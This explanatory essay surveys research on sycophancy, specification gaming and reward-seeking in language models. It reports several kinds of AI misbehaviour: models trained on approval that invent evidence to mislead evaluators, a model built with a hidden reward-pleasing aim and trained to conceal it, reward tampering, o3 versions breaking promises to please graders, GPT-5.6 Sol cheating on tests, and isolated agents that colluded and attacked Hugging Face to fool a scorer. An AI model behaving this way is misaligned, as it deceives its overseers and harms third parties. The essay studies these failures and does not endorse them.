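Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was obvious. Wen and colleagues studied a less visible effect of training on approval, where a model gets better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. They used ordinary RLHF and never told the models to deceive anyone.

One task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights first learned this task by imitating human answers. The team then trained it further with PPO, once with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. The other task was to write short programs, and a 7-billion-weight coding model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests available.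 The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

They then hired 35 people to judge answers and 10 computing and engineering students to judge programs. Each group saw outputs from before and after the extra training for 250 questions, without knowing which were which. The judges had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

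| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

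The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than random guessing.

The original question-answering model often defended a wrong answer badly, for instance by arguing for one option at first and ending with the other. After training, it argued consistently and supported its answers with invented statistics or quotations taken out of context. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. The faulty programs often passed all of these tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, against 58.3% for the original model's program, but the original program was easy to read and failed the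 evaluator's first test.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after the extra training, and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues used the same method to train models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their mistakes fooled people much less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

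Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment as an example of goal misspecification, in which developers give a model an imperfect proxy for what they want. They contrast it with the agent that ran past the coin, whose reward was correct. The question-answering and coding models were small by current standards and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the exact figures may not apply to today's chatbots. But the same difficulty should arise wherever people cannot check an answer properly, and more capable models will produce more answers that people cannot check.

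### What models do when they know the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured sycophancy by counting only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt, since a chatbot that agrees with a user who is right is not being sycophantic. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented users, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular user. A language model graded the replies, and in a check of 299 grades, 92% matched the majority of human graders.

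They gave the messages to 14 models. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed personal details also raised it, even when the conversation belonged to a different invented user. A long analytical text without personal details slightly lowered it. This suggests that the personal information, not the extra length, makes models more agreeable. OpenAI had also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

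### A model built to please its graders

Everyday sycophancy does not show whether a model has anything like a general aim of pleasing whoever grades it. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, deliberately built a model with such an aim, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025).

They first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. They then trained the model to exploit all but a few of these flaws. The model exploited the remaining flaws too, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. It had learned something closer to a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly than to a list of separate tricks. The team also trained it not to reveal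 this aim when asked.

Four teams of auditors, who did not know how the model had been trained, then looked for anything wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into features that are easier to interpret. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the aim.

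This model comes closer than any of the game-playing agents to pursuing reward itself. It would spoil a recipe to win a reward model's approval, even in conversations that no reward model was scoring. But it pursued the features it believed reward models score highly, and nobody tested whether it would seize control of a real reward. The researchers also taught it about the reward models' flaws and trained it to exploit them. The example therefore shows that such an aim is possible and that auditors with enough access can find it, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

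### Habit, pleasing the user or collecting approval

A chatbot that flatters people might have learned any of three things. It might have a habit of agreeing and praising, triggered by certain kinds of conversation. It might have the goal of pleasing the person it is talking to. Or it might have the goal of producing approval cues, such as high ratings, by any means available. All three lead to similar behaviour in an ordinary chat, but in the situations below, a capable chatbot's behaviour would depend on which one it had learned.

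| Situation | Habit of flattery | Goal of pleasing this user | Goal of getting approval cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sincerely wants harsh criticism | May flatter anyway | Criticises | Criticises if that earns a better rating |
| Someone other than the user, who dislikes flattery, rates the answer | May flatter anyway | Pleases the user | Pleases the rater |
| Bad advice would delight the user today and upset them next week, after the rating | May give it if it resembles past flattery | May warn the user, if it cares about next week | Gives the advice |
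| The chatbot can record a thumbs-up itself | Has no reason to | Has no reason to | Records one |

The effect of user profiles is evidence against a completely fixed habit, because the models' agreement depended on what they knew about the user. The effect fits the goal of pleasing a particular person, but it also fits a flexible habit that personal conversation triggers, like the habits that Turner expected his agent to form near people. The result with somebody else's conversation does not show which explanation is right, because a model could not know that the conversation belonged to another user and may have been trying to please the person it seemed to be talking to.

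New standing instructions removed much of GPT-4o's flattery within hours, without retraining. This fits somewhat better with the flattery being a habit than with the model having a strong goal of pleasing users, since a model with such a goal might have looked for ways around the instructions. However, a model with a weak goal of pleasing users and a stronger goal of following instructions could have responded the same way.

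The models that misled evaluators look more like approval-seekers, since they invented evidence and wrote programs that passed tests the evaluators had just written. But habit can also explain much of this. Training had rewarded the models for programs that passed simple tests, and the evaluators' tests were also simple, so a model in the habit of writing code that handles easy cases would pass both. A model that had earned reward for confident arguments full of figures could keep making them without predicting how anyone would react.

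Looking inside a model might help when its answers do not. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose in *Gotta Catch them all* that sycophancy comes in several forms, including agreement out of warmth, flattery in search of approval, and agreement to avoid conflict. They instructed the language model Gemma 2 to adopt each of these in 948 situations. A classifier given only the text of the replies identified the form 57.8% of the time, while one given the model's activations was always right from the fourteenth layer onwards.

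That perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because each form came with its own instructions, which the activations would reflect anyway. Jain and colleagues repeated the test without the instructions, using only situations meant to provoke one form or another, and still got 96.7%, but the classifier may have detected differences between the situations. All three forms also shared one main pattern of activation, and when the team removed the patterns specific to each form, the model's behaviour changed by less than 7%. The work supports the idea that similar flattery can have different causes inside a model, but it does not show which cause operates in a chatbot that has not been prompted to flatter.

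The evidence so far best supports habits that adjust to the user, perhaps with a weak goal of pleasing people. Outside Anthropic's constructed model, none of these studies gives much support to a goal of getting approval cues by any means, but they also gave models few chances to act on one. Coding agents are better subjects for studying whether models have such a goal because they can sometimes edit the tests that grade them, whereas a chatbot that can only write a reply cannot tamper with its rating.

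The distinction affects how bad the outcome could be. A more capable chatbot with a habit of flattery would flatter more persuasively. One with the goal of pleasing its user might manipulate the user into being easier to please. One with the goal of getting approval cues would have a reason to bypass people altogether and to stop anyone from correcting the ratings.

### Mink, and what a chatbot already knows

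Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the third kind of outcome in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to delight users so that they keep paying. In the simplest version of the story, Mink comes to want to delight users, and once it is powerful enough it keeps people in captivity, drugged and bred to be delighted by it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this too simple to be realistic. If the learned goal differs slightly from human delight, Mink might prefer artificial conversation partners that are easier to delight than people. If it differs more, Mink might want something that no longer resembles people or conversation. They argue that the goal an AI learns is only loosely related to what its developers rewarded, so a powerful AI's favourite outcome would probably be something nobody had predicted.

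Like Bostrom's story of paralysed faces, Mink's story does not show whether training would produce such a goal. Sycophancy in current chatbots provides some evidence for the first step, because it shows that training on approval can produce behaviour that developers did not want. It provides much less evidence for the later steps, because GPT-4o's flattery exaggerated something people do and was still recognisably about the user.

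Some researchers are more optimistic because a chatbot learns about human values before anyone rates its answers. Hibbard's machine would have had to work out the idea of happiness from faces and voices, whereas a language model is first trained on millions of descriptions of happiness, false smiles, flattery, addiction and good advice. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that human values are everywhere in this text and cannot be very complicated, since children learn them within a few years. They expect models to learn these values early, before they become capable enough to be dangerous. Later training would then only have to connect a chatbot's behaviour to an idea it already has, as Turner hoped to do with his robot and its idea of a diamond.

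The sycophancy research supports part of this. Shapira and colleagues' language model corrected users' mistakes when told to and endorsed the same mistakes when told to do that instead, so it evidently had some grasp of the difference. A chatbot that can explain why a drugged person's delight is not what its developers meant has a much better concept of happiness than a system that recognises smiles by their shape. This makes molecular smiley faces, or an equivalent mistake about what counts as a happy user, less likely than they seemed in 2008.

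Even if a model has the right concept, training may strengthen a different one. The same text describes courtiers, salespeople and students who work out what the examiner wants to hear, so the model also starts with the concept of pleasing whoever is judging. Honest help and pleasing the judge earn the same reward when raters judge well, but pleasing the judge earns more on prompts where the reward model prefers agreement. The reward model's mistakes therefore follow a pattern that is easy to learn, and Wentworth worried about this kind of mistake in the diamond proposal.

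Pretraining may also give a chatbot's behaviour some stability that Mink lacks. Much of what it imitates comes from people who do care about others, which is why Byrnes makes a partial exception for language models. How long this stability lasts probably depends on how much reinforcement learning follows. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, the original model's tendencies always count, but the reward model's scores count for more as β grows. A chatbot mostly behaves like the people it imitates after light training, but very heavy training makes it produce whatever the reward model scores highest.

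## Coding agents and the tests that grade them

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Developers train it on programming tasks and base much of the reward on automated tests, which run the agent's code and compare its output with the expected answer. Some agents have learned to pass the tests without doing the task, and many people take this as a sign that the agents want reward.

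The CoinRun and maze agents could not observe their reward, so it was reasonable to assume they were not pursuing it. That assumption is less safe for a language model, which is trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward before its own reinforcement learning begins.

### Four goals that look alike in training

Suppose developers ask an agent for a program that puts names in alphabetical order. The grader runs the program on ten lists of names, has a reward model score how clear the code is, and combines the results into a verdict. The training software then records the verdict as the reward:

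working program → passed tests → good verdict → high reward

The agent might want to solve the problem, pass the tests, satisfy the grader or obtain reward. If the tests are correct and the grader makes no mistakes, an agent with any of these goals has reason to write a clear program that works. For each pair of goals, the table gives a choice that would distinguish them, provided that the agent understands both options and believes they are real.

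| Pair of goals | Option that suits the first goal | Option that suits the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem or pass the tests | A correct program that fails a faulty test | A program that passes the faulty test but sorts some names wrongly |
| Solve the problem or satisfy the grader | A correct program that the grader marks down as untidy | A tidy program with a bug that the grader misses |
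| Solve the problem or obtain reward | A working program in a session that earns no reward | No program, but a high reward |
| Pass the tests or satisfy the grader | Code that passes every test but gets a bad verdict | Code that fails a test but gets a good verdict |
| Pass the tests or obtain reward | Passing every test in a session that earns no reward | Failing every test, but with a high reward |
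| Satisfy the grader or obtain reward | A good verdict that the software never records as reward | A bad verdict that the software records as a high reward |

Tests are often faulty. If one test in a hundred expects the wrong answer, an agent that solves every problem correctly passes 99% of them, while an agent that works out what each test expects can pass them all. Ordinary training therefore puts some pressure on an agent to care about tests or graders instead of the problem. It puts much less pressure on an agent to care about reward instead of the grader's verdict, because the software normally turns the verdict into reward automatically, so the agent seldom has to choose between the verdict and reward.

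### Turner on exploiting tests

Researchers often use the term "reward hacking" when an AI earns a high score in an unintended way, for example by storing the answers that the tests expect instead of writing a program to calculate them. People kept asking Turner whether such cases refuted his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In 2025 he replied that the term covers both specification gaming and reward optimization, in which an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. A reward optimizer might rewrite its reward function to always return the largest possible number, or look for the input that its reward model scores highest. Turner's essay was about reward optimization, and he considers nearly everything observed so far to be specification gaming. Before replying, he had nearly conceded the point and had drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions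 were wrong.

It is not always clear whether an AI has tampered with its reward function or with something the function reads. One commenter mentioned an AI that was told to make a function run faster and instead changed the timer to report zero seconds. Another participant thought the timer was something the reward function reads, like a camera, rather than part of the function. He suggested asking where the AI intervenes in the chain from its behaviour to its reward. By that standard, the known cases involve tampering with the grader's inputs, not the reward itself.

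Turner's main experimental evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained an assistant on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery, and then gave it a chance to change the code that calculated its reward. Turner says it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The paper reports 45 of 32,768, which is higher but still only about one in 730. Turner takes the low rate as support for his prediction that AIs would not care about tampering with their reward. However, a version trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, so learning milder kinds of gaming made the assistant somewhat more likely to tamper.

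An AI could also act for the sake of reward without tampering with anything. Turner said nobody had experimental data on this, because researchers had no reliable way to test why an AI acted as it did. An AI's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, is inconclusive evidence. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward for itself or as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AIs.

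Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a system would form its main goals before it knew anything about reward, as people do. But language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Their training data also includes claims that clever AIs always try to get reward, and they may do the same once they think of themselves as clever AIs. Turner also believes that developers who wanted a language model to prioritise reward could easily make it do so, perhaps just by telling it to.

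He still predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser. To prove him wrong, a credible published result would have to show a system that, when it can either complete the task or get more reward but not both, chooses the reward at least 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and its behaviour would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or examples that told it to maximise reward.

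His other prediction is about the cause. Even if such a system appeared, he would want evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not just from imitating stories about badly behaved AIs. Researchers could provide this by, for example, reproducing the result in a model trained on no text about AI.

### Why training might favour reward-seekers

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks Turner's 2022 argument covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents that excludes people and language models. PPO and the other methods in Turner's essay do not plan, but they can still produce a network that does, much as evolution produced people who plan. A language model trained with PPO might learn to predict which actions will earn reward in an unfamiliar task and choose them. It would then be optimizing reward, even though PPO never did. Gwern regards reward hacking by Claude as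 an example.

This shows that a trained network could plan for reward, but a network that plans could also aim at working programs or passed tests. Seth Herd, who has studied how the brain uses reward in making decisions, thinks a capable planner will usually settle on reward. In his view, people pursue reward but are bad at it. He thinks they would refuse a machine that gave them a lifetime of perfect experiences partly because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid and unpleasant. He expects more rational agents to pursue future reward more accurately. But this argument can explain almost any choice as a clumsy attempt to get reward, including choices that look like evidence against it.

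*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes that a motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen that motive. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where the software keeps a copy of each reward. If the agent edits the log, the reward used in training does not change, so training does not strengthen the motive. But if it cannot edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests, and training strengthens the motive along with the behaviour.

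By this reasoning, very different agents can do equally well in training:

- A reward-seeker does whatever earns the most reward.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as a world full of paperclips, and earns reward so that developers will deploy it with that goal intact.
- An agent with a mixture of narrower motives may want to pass tests in some situations and please the reward model in others.

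An agent that wants to do what the developers intended gets slightly less reward whenever the tests or the reward model are wrong. Mallen and Shlegeris think a general motive such as reward-seeking also has an advantage when an agent meets a new kind of task. The agent's narrower motives may not apply there, but it may still work out what the grader will reward, and each success strengthens the general motive. That advantage would be small if developers used only a few kinds of reward, since a few narrow motives would then be enough.

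Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to be thorough enough for these differences in reward to fully determine a model's goals. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned them more reward, so they behave more like the model that pretraining produced. As in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, training that stops short of the best possible score can leave a less rewarding goal in place. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives, which was a large part of the dispute about diamonds.

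The model also suggests that developers could test for reward-seeking by making a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew the developers would then try to train the tendency out of it. An agent with the intended goal would refuse, but so would an agent that cared more about keeping its influence after training, because it would want to hide its motives.

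### Setting the grader against the user

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards when users or developers want something else. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They studied four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

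Some of these versions openly discussed their graders. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user and gave an even number. However, stating the grader's preference in a prompt is a poor way to measure motives, because a model may disbelieve it or suspect a test. One model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that.

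So the researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy of the model read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy read the opposite. The documents described what each party preferred but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

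gap = how often the model uses comprehensions when it believes the grader wants them and users do not − how often it uses them when it believes users want them and the grader does not

If the gap is well above zero, the model follows the grader more than the user. Højmark and colleagues also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law, and repeated the comparison with two other matters of coding style. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model followed the grader more as reinforcement learning went on, while its preferences between users, leadership and the law changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

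They then tried a choice with more at stake. In the new documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the other way around. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
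|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader valued honesty. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

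The team checked the method on models whose aims they knew. It mostly identified which party each model had learned to please, though a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they cheated by altering the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the rise suggests that the models had learned to care about what graders want in general, and not only to alter tests.

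A simple habit of passing tests does not easily explain these results. The models changed their style to suit the grader even in choices that normally don't affect whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader. When researchers suppressed this representation, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The litter robot's policy had no such representation.

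However, the o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and teaching a model false beliefs may change it in other ways. The results also don't distinguish between all four goals. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is a weaker condition than Turner's. They separated satisfying the grader from satisfying users, but they never offered o3 a high reward without the grader's approval. Their experiment also doesn't show whether the model seeks approval as an end or as a means to something else. Turner's predictions are therefore still unresolved, although researchers now have some of the data he said were missing.

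### What METR found in 2026

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with its standard software (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered information about hidden tests or expected answers.

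The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these figures reliable.

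The rate of cheating is weak evidence of why the model cheated. An agent could cheat because it wants to pass tests, satisfy graders or obtain reward, or because it has a habit of taking shortcuts. METR was testing ability rather than motives, and it believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. The cheating does show that the model was not simply trying to solve each problem within the rules.

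An incident the following month provides better evidence about motives. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of agents, and some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and worked together on getting passing scores anyway. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents involved in the incident were copies of an unreleased model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR for the investigation.

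The agents had already found a way to produce the answers. But they believed that the scorer would check a record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Acting on this mistaken belief fits the goal of satisfying a grader better than a habit of repeating whatever had earned reward before. The runs were also an evaluation rather than training, so a passing score may not have earned any reward.

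Other behaviour does not fit the idea that each agent wanted only its own high score. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. Other agents had pressed them to do this, in at least one case by pointing out that the agent had no score left to lose. According to a short summary by Greenblatt (2026), agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer, but some said they wanted solutions to their tasks or access to shared resources. The investigators also found that agents were generally inclined to help each other. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

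Trying to deceive or tamper with a scorer is closer to reward optimization than storing a few expected answers is. Turner's criteria for proving his prediction wrong include deceiving the process that assigns reward. But they also require a clear choice between reward and the task, and an agent with an impossible task could not choose to complete it. An agent that would have preferred to do the task honestly might have behaved the same way once it concluded it couldn't.

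The evidence about the agents' reasons comes largely from their chains of thought, which can be read in the different ways Turner described. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools that made mistakes. They did not investigate how training produced the behaviour or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

Together with the o3 experiment, this makes it unsafe to assume that a language model trained heavily on coding takes no interest in its grader. Nobody has shown that such a model reliably prefers reward itself to the things that usually accompany it. One commenter on Turner's reply suggested an intermediate description, that models like o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense that allows tampering with the tests. He thought this goal was closer to reward than to what people intended, but he did not think o3 would bypass the task and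 set its own reward if it could.

### Whether the difference matters

It made little difference to the people at Hugging Face whether the agents wanted reward or only a passing score. Another commenter on Turner's reply doubted that the distinction was relevant in general, because an AI in ordinary use probably has no reward number to overwrite. Someone replied that future AIs may keep learning after release, and would then have one.

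As with the smile-trained agent, the harm depends on how open-ended the goal is and on its place in the chain. An agent that wants to pass the current test can stop once it has passed, although it may do a lot of damage first. A reward-seeker might also care only about the current task. Mallen and Shlegeris consider reward-seekers easier to control than schemers because reward-seekers would probably keep responding to whatever earned reward, though they could still try to overpower people.

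The difference matters more for predicting what an agent will do. Suppose a user asks for a program and supplies no tests. An agent that wants to solve the problem writes a good program. One that wants to pass tests has none to pass and may fall back on old habits. One that wants to satisfy a grader may work carefully only if it thinks someone is checking. All three could have had the same record in training. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed that graders valued honesty, so a developer who had seen only those results might have thought it trustworthy.

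Developers also need to know an agent's motive to choose a remedy. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes ordinary reward hacking, which calls for a better specification of the task, from tampering with the reward signal, which calls for systems in which the agent cannot control that signal. Correcting faulty tests helps with an agent that wants to pass them, because passing then requires a working program. It does much less to change an agent that wants to satisfy its grader. If the grader is perfect, that agent behaves well whenever it expects to be graded, so training does not push it toward a different goal. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked because running right then earned less reward, but a capable agent that wanted to satisfy its grader would adapt to the new levels and earn as much as before.

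Training against bad behaviour may have a similar weakness. Højmark and colleagues worry that it could teach a grader-pleaser what graders want in particular situations without changing its underlying preference. In another method, inoculation prompting, developers who cannot stop an agent from exploiting its tests during training tell it that exploiting them is allowed. The agent can then earn reward this way without disobeying instructions, so training is less likely to weaken its motive to follow them. Højmark and colleagues note that this helps only partly, and that models trained this way can still behave badly in new situations.

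One proposal would work only for agents that want approval or reward. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that if an AI wants a high score from a grader, developers can easily give it one without changing its weights. This might remove the AI's reason to break into anything. It would have no effect on an agent that exploits tests out of habit, and very little on a schemer that wants long-term power.

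It may also become harder to tell whether any of these remedies has worked. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had noticed, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed worse behavior. If a future model showed far fewer signs of cheating, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says that outsiders could not rule this out by testing the model before release and would need extensive access to the developer's internal systems.
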